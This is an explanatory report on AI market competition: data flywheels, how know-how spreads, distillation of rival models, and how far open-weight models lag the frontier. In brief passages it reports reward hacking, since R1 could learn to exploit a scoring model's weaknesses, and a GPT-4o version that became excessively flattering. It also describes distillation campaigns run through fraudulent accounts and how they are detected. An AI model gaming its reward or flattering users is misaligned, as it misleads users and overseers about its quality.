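Bing is a much larger follower than Cliqz. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) took 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and followed them for a year. They measured quality by how often users clicked the top result. Because people's reasons for searching can change as a news story ages, they counted only the changes in clicks that they could trace to a new top result. They estimate that each doubling of past searches for a term raises the click rate by about half a percentage point, and that Google's data would raise Bing's average from 23.5% to 24.8%, or one more click on the top result in every 77 searches.

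Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, found gains of roughly similar size at Yahoo. As the number of searches for a term grew from one to 5,000, its click rate rose by 3–5 percentage points. Allcott and colleagues' estimates imply a rise of 6.1 percentage points for the same change.

The Bing estimates may be consistent with the finding that Cliqz gained nothing on common searches from the last 80% of its data. Going from 20% of the data to 100% is only 2.3 doublings. At Bing's rate of improvement, that would raise the click rate by a little over one percentage point, and people rating a few hundred searches could easily miss a difference that small.

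Data matters more to a new firm than to an established firm in second place. If we extrapolate from the Bing estimates, a search engine with an equally good algorithm but a hundredth of Bing's data would have a click rate of about 20%. That is 3.5 percentage points below Bing's rate, while Bing's rate is only 1.3 points below what it could achieve with Google's data.

The type of data matters too. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari et al., 2019) studied Amazon's forecasts of product demand. The forecasts for a product became more accurate as its sales history grew longer, with diminishing returns. Data on more products generally didn't help. This suggests that a large shop has little forecasting advantage over a small one that has sold the same item for just as long.

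### How diminishing returns slow the flywheel

Suppose an AI model's error rate is proportional to n^(−0.1), where n is the amount of user data. The exponent is only an illustration, but it shows how slowly a lead in data can turn into a lead in quality:

| Leader's data, relative to follower's | Leader's error rate, relative to follower's |
| --- | --- |
| 2 times | 7% lower |
| 10 times | 21% lower |
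| 100 times | 37% lower |
| 1,000 times | 50% lower |

This is the same formula as the learning curve, with b = 0.1 and error in place of cost. The learning rate is 6.7%, compared with about 20% for chips.

Whether a lead in users keeps growing depends on how strongly users respond to lower error rates. Suppose a developer gains 5% more users, relative to its rival, whenever its relative error rate falls by 1%. If it starts with a 10% advantage in users, the extra data eventually cut its errors by about 1%, which brings in another 5%. Those users bring in another 2.5%, and so on, until the advantage levels off near 20%, twice its original size. For the lead to keep growing, each 1% fall in errors would have to bring in more than 10% more users. If the two developers also learned from each other's users, with the spillover coefficient of 0.3 found in memory chips, that threshold would rise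 to about 19%.

Users probably notice the absolute difference in errors more than the relative one. A tenfold lead in data would cut an error rate of 50% to about 40%, which is easy to notice, but it would cut a rate of 5% only to about 4%. As models get better, the same lead becomes harder to notice on simple requests. Long tasks are an exception because errors accumulate. If a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that fails at 1% of steps completes the task 61% of the time. Cutting its failure rate per step to 0.8% raises that to 67%.

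### Do people switch to the better product?

In search, quality has little effect on what people use. Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,354 people who searched the web on desktop computers, 96% of whom mostly used Google. They asked one group to choose a search engine and helped them set it as their default. Only 1.2% of the Google users in that group chose Bing. The researchers offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% of the Google users accepted. When the two weeks ended and these people could choose freely, a third stayed with Bing. Two-thirds of those who stayed said it was better than they had expected.

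The team paid people to switch to Bing, then made Bing worse for some of them by reversing the order of its results. These users rated Bing lower, but few of them left. The change reduced Bing's share by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the true loss is unlikely to be more than 9 points.

Allcott and colleagues combined these findings with their estimates of what data is worth to Bing. They calculate that if Google gave Bing its data on searches and clicks, Google's share of the US desktop market would stay at 88.9%. The flywheel, in which more users bring more data and so a better product, has almost no effect in their simulations. If everyone thought about which search engine to use, could switch without effort and knew how good each one was, Bing's share would rise from 11.1% to 24.2%. The extra data from these new users would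 then raise it only to 24.3%.

They describe the data part of their analysis as more speculative than the rest. It covers only clicks and searches, so it leaves out other benefits of size, such as having the money for a larger index of web pages. It also omits how data affects investment. Klein and colleagues describe a theory in which the leader can use its data to copy any improvement cheaply, so rivals see no point in making one. In that case, data could protect a leader even if users never responded to small differences in quality.

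On this evidence, Google is protected from rivals mainly because most people never try another search engine. An AI assistant preinstalled on a phone could benefit in the same way, even if its developer learned nothing from its users.

US courts have treated data as important anyway. In 2024 a federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Before Judge Amit Mehta decided on a remedy, the economists who ran the Bing study wrote in ProMarket that data sharing was unlikely to shift market shares much. In September 2025 Mehta ordered Google to give qualified competitors part of its search index and some of its data on users' searches and clicks. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to postpone the sharing during the appeal. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already gives rival search engines a right to request such data. Klein and colleagues think data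 sharing is necessary for more competition but probably not sufficient. Their view is compatible with the Bing result, since a newcomer has more to gain from the data than Bing does.

In AI, the customers most likely to switch are often the ones whose data the developer can't use. Garicano and Saa-Requejo note that companies using a model through an API can change providers easily. Those companies' contracts usually bar the developer from training on their data. Consumers let developers train on far more of their data, but if they behave like Google's users, few will leave for a slightly better assistant. Individual programmers may be an exception, because they notice when code fails and many use personal accounts.

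### Learning about everyone and learning about one person

The search studies mostly concern what a firm learns by pooling many people's data. Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, call this across-user learning. They contrast it with within-user learning, in which a firm uses a customer's own history to serve that customer better. An AI assistant that remembers a user's projects and preferences is an example of within-user learning.

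Learning from each user's own sessions affects competition differently from learning from all users' pooled data. Suppose an assistant learns only from each user's own sessions, and the error formula with an exponent of 0.1 applies to the number of sessions. After 100 sessions, its error rate for that user is 37% lower than it was after the first. If the user then switches to an equally good rival, the rival has to learn from scratch, and the error rate rises by 58%. That is more than twice the 26% increase from moving to a rival that has pooled a tenth as much data. But new users gain nothing from other people's sessions, so the leader has no advantage in attracting them.

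Both kinds of learning differ from learning in a factory. Hagiu and Wright note in an earlier version of their paper, *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (2020), that learning from data makes customers willing to pay more, whereas a factory's experience lowers its costs. A product can also improve while people are still using it, so a subscriber may care which developer will learn fastest. Expectations could then favor the leader, because customers would want to join the product they expected others to join. But Oxera's *Data enabled learning policy implications* (2021), which explains the theory for policymakers, argues that this is less likely with data than with ordinary network effects, where people join a service because other people are on it.

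An advantage from pooled data can also disappear. Oxera gives the example of speech recognition, where better AI and public datasets removed most of the need for a firm's own customer data. Better technology doesn't erode a social network's advantage in this way, because its users still want to reach each other. Hagiu has written that it is "usually wrong" to think customer data gives a firm an unbeatable advantage, according to Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge—and When It Can’t*.

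Stored memory could still make people reluctant to leave an assistant. In *The Memory Wars*, Brcic (2025) calls it the strongest form of lock-in so far and argues that its value to the user grows more than proportionally with the amount stored. The search and forecasting studies found diminishing returns instead, and Brcic gives no measurements to support the claim. Much of what an assistant needs to know about someone, such as their job, current projects and preferred style, might fit on a few pages that they could give to a competing assistant. Brcic proposes requiring developers to make memories portable, which would remove most of the difficulty of switching.

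*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) focuses more on what the developer can do with a history that its user has largely forgotten. Dorri and Zwick expect users to depend most on an assistant's memory in long relationships with high stakes, such as those involving health or money. Rights to see, delete and move the records should weaken the effect. The paper is conceptual and has no data, and nobody seems to have measured how much a few years of stored memory reduces switching between assistants.

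Personal histories might also help a developer improve its product for everyone. Schäfer and Sapi found that Yahoo's search engine learned faster from additional users when it had more data on each one. If the same is true of AI assistants, a developer with long user histories could improve its product for all users faster than its rivals can, provided users let it train on those histories.

### When the customer does the learning

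A company that builds an application on someone else's model learns how that model behaves, where it fails and how best to adapt it. This knowledge can tie the company to the model even if the developer never sees the company's data. Xu and colleagues, who study this case, also use the term "data flywheel", but the learning they describe lowers the customer's costs and leaves the underlying model unchanged.

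The model has two periods. First, an established developer chooses a fee and a level of openness, which covers everything from documentation and tools to downloadable weights. A customer then adapts the developer's model for its application. In the second period, a rival offers an equally capable model for a low fee, and the customer decides whether to switch. Its adaptation costs in the second period are:

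cost of staying = c × quality² / ((1 + f × earlier use) × (1 + developer's openness now))

cost of switching = c × quality² / ((1 + developer's earlier openness) × (1 + rival's openness now))

Here c scales the costs and f is the strength of the customer's learning. The developer's earlier openness lowers switching costs because some of what it published, such as tools for adapting and testing models, also works with the rival's model. In the second period both developers are fully open and charge the same low fee, so the customer stays only if f × earlier use is at least equal to the developer's earlier openness.

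Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a high fee of 2.5, a low fee of 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5. With those numbers, the developer's most profitable choices in the first period are:

| Strength of learning (f) | Fee | Openness | Outcome in the second period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.50 | Customer switches |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | Customer stays |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.29 | Customer stays |

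When learning is weak, keeping the customer isn't worthwhile, so the developer opens its model fully, charges a high fee while it can and accepts that the customer will leave. When learning is somewhat stronger, keeping the customer becomes worthwhile, and the developer does so by publishing less. When learning is stronger still, a low fee encourages so much use that the customer stays because of the experience it has built up, and the developer can be fairly open again. Open documentation or weights are therefore not reliable signs that customers can easily leave.

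A law requiring full openness could backfire in this last case. The developer could no longer keep the customer, so it would have no reason to charge a low fee. It would raise the fee from 0.5 to 2.5, which would make the application's quality 39% lower in the first period despite the greater openness. In the second period, quality would be 9% higher because the rival's model would be easier to adapt.

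The result depends on how much of the customer's experience is specific to one AI model. If the customer can reuse its experience after switching, the developer has less hold over it and the harm from the law can disappear. Test suites and data pipelines probably work with most AI models, but knowledge of one model's odd failures doesn't transfer. Xu and colleagues' economic model can't be used to determine how much experience carries over, and it assumes that the two developers' AI models are equally capable.

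### User data or built environments?

Language models may depend on user data less than search engines do. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that this has been true since late 2024, when developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts a hard problem many times, software checks the answers, and the training process strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. The developer needs good problems, reliable ways of checking answers and virtual environments for the model to work in, such as a simulated computer with a broken program to fix. It can build all of these without customers. Goldstein and Salib conclude that user data is "to a first approximation, irrelevant".

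They also think that too much user data can make a model worse. Their example is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025, which became excessively flattering after OpenAI trained it partly on users' reactions. This shows that users' approval is a poor guide to quality, but other kinds of user data, such as whether a program ran, don't have this problem.

Goldstein and Salib's argument is strongest for mathematics and other fields where software can check the answer. They accept that user data may matter again as developers train models for a wider range of work. An AI learning to do an electrician's job, for example, might have to watch real repairs and direct the person making them. Even then, they doubt that the volume of data would be what limits developers.

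A more immediate objection is that users can help a developer decide which environments to build. A developer with millions of users sees which tasks they bring and where its model fails, while a newcomer has to guess. Records of use can also become environments. When a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, the session contains a real problem, the surrounding code and often a set of tests that show whether the fix worked. With permission, a developer could use all three to train its next model, which would make Goldstein and Salib's distinction between user data and built environments much less clear.

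Coding is therefore where usage is most likely to improve a system enough to attract more users. The usage data are informative, AI developers can train on at least some of them, the training methods suit them, and programmers notice which agent is better. Garicano and Saa-Requejo otherwise expect customers to keep control of their data, but they accept that AI developers may benefit from such a loop in coding.

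But a follower has other sources of coding data. Public repositories contain a lot of code with tests, which anyone can turn into training environments. A developer can also train on its own engineers' sessions with its agents without needing customers' permission. A follower with few customers but several hundred engineers could therefore collect similar data, though less of it and from a narrower range of work.

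## How does know-how about building and running AI reach rivals?

Developers also learn by training and running models, and some of this know-how reaches rivals within months. OpenAI announced the first reasoning model in September 2024. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a comparable one 130 days later and published much of its method. Some followers also train on a leader's outputs, which helps them, though several outside analysts doubt it is the main reason for their progress. Skill in running large systems is probably harder to copy, and a developer that lacks chips can make less use of it. Nobody seems to have estimated the spillover coefficient, s, for any of this know-how.

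### What a developer learns by training and serving models

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1. Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before answering. DeepSeek relied mainly on reinforcement learning, scoring the model's own attempts at problems.

Such training can go wrong in several ways. One setting limits how much a single update can change the model. DeepSeek found that too low a limit made the model worse, while too high a limit could make training unstable. Software can check a sum, but DeepSeek had to use a second AI model to score how helpful a reply was. If training went on too long, R1 could learn to exploit the second model's weaknesses, so DeepSeek used these scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage.

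Choosing the training problems also took work. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it could not easily check them. It collected 7,655 problems from programming contests, but the contests had not published the tests that decide whether a program works. DeepSeek had an older model write new tests, used correct programs to filter out faulty ones, and then kept those that caught errors in incorrect programs.

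To serve a model cheaply, a developer has to avoid unnecessary computation. V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion (5.5%) for each token, or word fragment. It sends each token to a few specialized parts, known as experts. Some experts process far more tokens than others, so DeepSeek runs extra copies of the heavily used ones.

CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that R1's training cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. Those figures leave out most of the experiments that came first. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, AI developers spend most of their computing power on experiments. A follower that learns from a rival which settings work can skip some of those experiments.

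Developers learn to detect misuse in a similar way, by seeing a lot of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a request for careful data analysis. One such request looks harmless, but if hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, someone is probably collecting training data. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed in ordinary customers' requests to hide what it was doing. Anthropic deliberately spreads what it learns by sharing technical indicators of such activity with other AI developers and cloud companies.

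### From o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024. It disclosed in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, and that accuracy kept rising with more training and more time to think about each problem. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's standard model solved roughly a tenth of the problems, o1-preview solved 45%, and the full o1, still unreleased, solved 74%.

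OpenAI did not publish the algorithm or the problems it used to train o1. It showed a few examples of the model's reasoning but gave users only summaries, citing "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop rivals from training on the reasoning.

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. It solved 80% of the AIME problems. DeepSeek had not started from nothing in September, because it had already published its training algorithm, GRPO, earlier in 2024. For each problem, the model writes 16 solutions, and each scores 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. (DeepSeek also rewarded a standard format, which this leaves out.) GRPO then compares each solution with the other 15:

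advantage = (score − average score of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 scores

If four of the 16 solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The usual alternative, PPO, needs a second model of about the same size to predict the scores. In a test on a smaller model, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO, and it did almost as well after careful tuning, which a rival that reads this can skip.

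DeepSeek first applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to its base model without fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Accuracy on the AIME math competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempted solutions. But the solutions from this model, R1-Zero, were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore had people and AI models rewrite thousands of the correct ones, trained the base model on them and continued with reinforcement learning. It used the improved model to produce about 600,000 more correct solutions and added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing. It then trained on all of these and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

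Guo and colleagues also published test scores for each stage. The version trained only on the rewritten solutions solved 59% of AIME problems, well below R1-Zero, but more reinforcement learning reversed most of the drop. A rival that tries the same method and sees a similar drop will know that it doesn't necessarily indicate a mistake.

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of bypassing its restrictions to obtain o1's hidden reasoning, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. DeepSeek's researchers replied that R1's success did not depend on rivals' outputs, as Scientific American reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. They acknowledge that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Those answers may have given R1-Zero a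 better starting point. R1-Zero's later improvement came from its own attempts at problems, which is hard to explain by copying. But this is DeepSeek's account, and outsiders cannot inspect its training data to check it.

OpenAI's announcement probably helped competitors even if they copied nothing, because it showed them that the approach was worth devoting a lot of computing power to. Epoch AI compares such cases to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first showed it was possible. Several developers released reasoning models within months of o1, and Epoch AI heard secondhand that Anthropic had reproduced the method in about two weeks.

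The same thing happened in biology. A small academic team knew only the outline of the design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, but built a similar system within seven months of its release. The team's system scored 80.3% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. Knowing that something works can tell followers where to look, but they still have to find many of the details by experiment.

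The 130 days are the time between the releases of o1 and R1. OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it, so its real lead was longer. R1 also seems to have needed less computing power. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10^24 operations for R1 and guesses about ten times as many for o1.

### Open weights, staff and contractors

Papers such as DeepSeek's describe methods and settings but rarely include the daily record of faults and repairs. An exception is OPT, a model that Meta released in 2022 with its training logbook. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes OPT in a list of useful open models.

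An open-weight release gives rivals a finished model. R1's license, for example, lets them modify the model and sell the result. They can also study its architecture and collect as much of its reasoning as they like. But they don't get the training data or code, so they may be unable to build the next version themselves.

DeepSeek used R1 to teach reasoning to smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. According to Epoch AI, this took about 800,000 examples. The version with 32 billion parameters solved 73% of AIME problems, nearly as many as R1, but the version with 1.5 billion solved only 29%.

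Know-how also moves from China to the United States this way. Thinking Machines, an American developer, used outputs from Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling, according to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an analysis by the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital.

Staff who change employers can bring unpublished knowledge, such as which experiments failed. But as in the rest of the software industry, they leave behind the code and colleagues that made some of that knowledge useful. Epoch AI points out that people also move to the leading developers. Early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The author list of DeepSeek's R1 paper marks only five of about 195 people as having left the company,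 and none of the 18 core contributors.

Know-how may also spread through contractors. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, says that finding good training problems is now often the hardest part of preparing data for fine-tuning, especially problems that come with an environment for reinforcement learning. A company that builds these for one developer learns which kinds are useful and can build similar ones for the developer's rivals. A contract can keep a particular set of problems exclusive, but stopping the contractor from using what it learned while writing them is harder. The contractor may never find out, though, how the developer combined the problems or how much each one helped.

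The Interconnected blog post *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that China will develop its own suppliers of training data because the business is easy to enter. No public data seem to show how much know-how moves through contractors. Chip equipment makers may similarly carry knowledge between competing chipmakers.

### How much do followers gain from distillation?

Strictly speaking, distillation means training one model to match the probabilities that another assigns to every possible next token. Developers don't reveal enough of those probabilities to outsiders, so a follower usually trains on text the leading model generates.

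The written reasoning can matter much more than the final answer. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this by training a small open-weight model, with 3 billion parameters, on reasoning written by commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI:

| Training material | Accuracy on GSM8K (easier mathematics) | Accuracy on MATH (harder mathematics) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
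| Questions with the commercial models' reasoning | 52–55% | 12–16% |

The reasoning greatly raised accuracy on the easier problems. On the harder ones, it added at most five percentage points over answers alone, possibly because such a small model could not follow it. Summaries of the reasoning helped less than the full text but were still useful, so OpenAI's decision to show summaries would reduce this leak but not stop it.

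In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting data. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

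Interconnects estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax could have gathered 150–400 billion tokens between them. That is substantial compared with the roughly 20 billion that Olmo 3, an open model Lambert helped build, used for one stage of fine-tuning. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to make much difference to its next model.

The US government went further in September 2026, when a joint cybersecurity advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. But the advisory's evidence on R1 is weak. Its list of source models for R1 and V3 omits o1, and most of the models on it came out after R1, including GPT-5 and every Claude model listed. Some of these may have contributed to later updates of R1 or V3, but not to the original R1.

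China's Ministry of Commerce called US allegations about AI distillation groundless and said distillation is a common practice that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

In July 2026, a White House adviser accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had gone public only on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Two weeks is far too short to train a whole model, but a developer can add examples late in training, and MiniMax had redirected its data collection in a day. Lambert still thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, because developers normally have a lot of work left after the stage where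 distilled data helps most.

Analysts outside the companies and governments involved mostly expect distillation to help followers moderately. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it lets a follower come close to a leader's broad capabilities with several times less computing power, but doubts that this would make up for a tenfold shortage. If the saving were threefold, for example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would still be at about a threefold disadvantage. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that distillation helps but doesn't expect Chinese progress to slow massively without it. According to Interconnected, losing it would be a temporary setback that would hurt independent Chinese developers most, because they have less data of their own than the large technology companies.

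The benefit of distillation is probably shrinking. In reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts, so a follower cannot simply replace them with a rival's answers. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as this kind of training accounts for more of a model's final performance. The strongest model also isn't always the best one to distill from. Researchers building open models have found it hard to use the newest models for this, and have sometimes had better results with a smaller one.

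### What keeps know-how from spreading

Some developers have become more secretive. Google at first showed users Gemini's reasoning but later hid it, probably because it feared distillation, and Alibaba keeps its best models closed. Others have become more open. After R1, Baidu released an open-weight model despite its earlier commitment to closed ones, and in the summer of 2026 Moonshot and Zhipu released Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 with open weights. Licenses can still limit who benefits. Moonshot's license requires companies that sell access to K3 and earn more than $20 million to sign a separate agreement.

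OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, but these terms have less effect on developers willing to break them. Interconnects notes that no company had taken action against small developers for doing so. An American company that respects the terms can legally learn from Kimi but not from Claude. The companies that Anthropic accused allegedly used fake accounts to learn from Claude anyway.

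Security measures make copying more expensive. Anthropic has tightened its checks on the types of account that distillers most often exploit, and the US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. Altered answers could harm legitimate customers wrongly suspected of distillation. According to Interconnects, stopping distillation completely is almost impossible while a model is on sale. A leader could keep its best model in-house or offer it only to selected customers, but would give up revenue.

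Export controls limit the chips a follower can get, and a follower with few chips can test fewer of the ideas it reads about. Similarly, a company with few IT staff gains little from hiring people with IT know-how. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Those two companies still spent much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they had to do their own research despite what they learned from rivals.

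Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so export controls limit it too. Interconnects describes distillation more as a way around a chip shortage, because the leader's own computers generate the data. Both can be right, since the follower still needs chips to train on the data it collects. Companies may also get around the controls. The Taiwanese outlet TechNews reported in *Kimi K3 遭白宮官員點名，蒸餾 Fable 並違規使用 GB300 訓練* (2026) that a White House official claimed Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand.

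### Is the spillover coefficient rising or falling?

The spillover coefficient probably depends on which developers the know-how comes from. Leading American developers hide more of their models' reasoning, watch for distillation and rely more on training that followers have to repeat for themselves, all of which lowers the coefficient for what followers learn from them. The coefficient for what others learn from open-weight developers has probably risen, because they now release much stronger models, often with detailed reports. These are inferences from how developers behave, and no one has measured either coefficient.

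When one developer is far ahead, it matters a great deal which way know-how leaks. Suppose the leader has 10 units of experience and the follower has 1. If each gains 0.3 units from every unit of the other's experience (s = 0.3), the leader has 10.3 units and the follower 4, a ratio of 2.6. Now suppose the leader becomes more secretive and the follower more open, so that the follower gains only 0.1 per unit and the leader gains 0.5. The leader then has 10.5 units and the follower 2, a ratio of 5.3. Almost all of the change comes from the leader's secrecy, because the follower has so little experience to share.

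Open followers can help each other more than they help the leader. Suppose three followers each have 1 unit and learn 0.5 from each unit the other followers have. Each follower ends up with 3 units and the leader with 11.5, so the ratio of the leader's units to each follower's falls to 3.8.

To estimate s, economists would need to know each developer's experience over time, measured for example by the computing power it had used for experiments and training. They would also need to know the result, such as how much computing power it took to reach a fixed score on tests that developers had not seen. Companies keep most of these figures secret. Even with the figures, it would be hard to separate spillovers from general progress, since better chips and public research help all developers at once.

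Sudden changes in access would help with this problem. If Anthropic disclosed when it cut off each developer, economists could check whether those developers then fell behind similar ones that had never relied on Claude. They could do the same with the date Google began hiding Gemini's reasoning. They could also use job histories, like those Tambe and Hitt used for IT workers, to test whether developers improve faster after hiring from the leader.

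## Have leads in AI lasted so far?

Leads in released AI models have been short. Between November 2025 and March 2026, first place on one widely used index passed between OpenAI and Google four times. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, match the leading closed models after roughly three to eight months, depending on who measures the lag and how. Revenue and computing power are much more concentrated than these short leads suggest, and it is hard to tell whether experience or money keeps them concentrated.

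### Counting the days

A capability lag is the time between a leading model reaching a level of performance and a follower matching it. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model scored 337 on a performance index. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the first publicly available closed model to score as high was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro.

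By December 3 nobody had released a better open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. A lag grows by one day every day until a follower releases something better, and then it drops. If a follower releases a model every 120 days and is 60 days behind each time, its lag swings between 60 and 180 days and averages 120. Figures for release days, such as the 95 days Raschka gives for Kimi K3, therefore make followers look closer than they usually are.

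Epoch AI instead averages over time, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag, measured from that date, averaged four months. To allow for error, Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from resampled test results. Its rule favors open-weight models, because one counts as level if it comes out ahead in just 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

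The rule matters because the scores are close together. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on April 20, 2026. The first closed model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 five months earlier. But that difference is well within the margin of error. If K2.6 counts as level with every closed model released up to the end of January, its lag falls from five months to two and a half.

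Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of about three months for January 2023 to October 2025, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The later figure of four months is inside that range, and Epoch AI calculated it differently, so the two figures are not good evidence that followers are falling further behind. The lag also varied a lot. DeepSeek took about 14 months to match GPT-4. But in the summer of 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

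### Why some estimates are twice as long

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, though, V4 looked as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

CAISI's results show how both impressions could arise:

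| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench, private (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% |

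Both models score so close to perfect on the mathematics test that it can't measure how much better one is than the other. The gap is wide on the two tests that CAISI describes as held out, meaning developers could not easily have trained on them. Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. But tuning probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because V4 did worst on the hacking challenges, which are public. It may be weaker at long tasks than at exam questions.

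To combine the tests, CAISI used a method that education researchers developed for comparing students who sit different exams. Each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI scales the results so that 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 13 times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI is an American agency and V4 is a Chinese model, but CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which gives some reassurance that the comparison is fair.

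The lag has been shorter than eight months even on CAISI's tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of June 2026, was level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. GLM-5.2's developer, Zhipu, had placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, which would have meant a lag of two months at most. But it scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8.

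Kimi K3 is a more extreme example. Arena, which ranks models by having people compare their work, put K3 ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American AI leaders and officials had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. A week later, two government evaluators, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, but the leading models did so 20 times on average.

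There are now several estimates of the lag in cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks that test one skill at a time. It was nearly seven months behind in a long simulated attack, though AISI had fewer of these simulations and treats them as weaker evidence. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underrated them.

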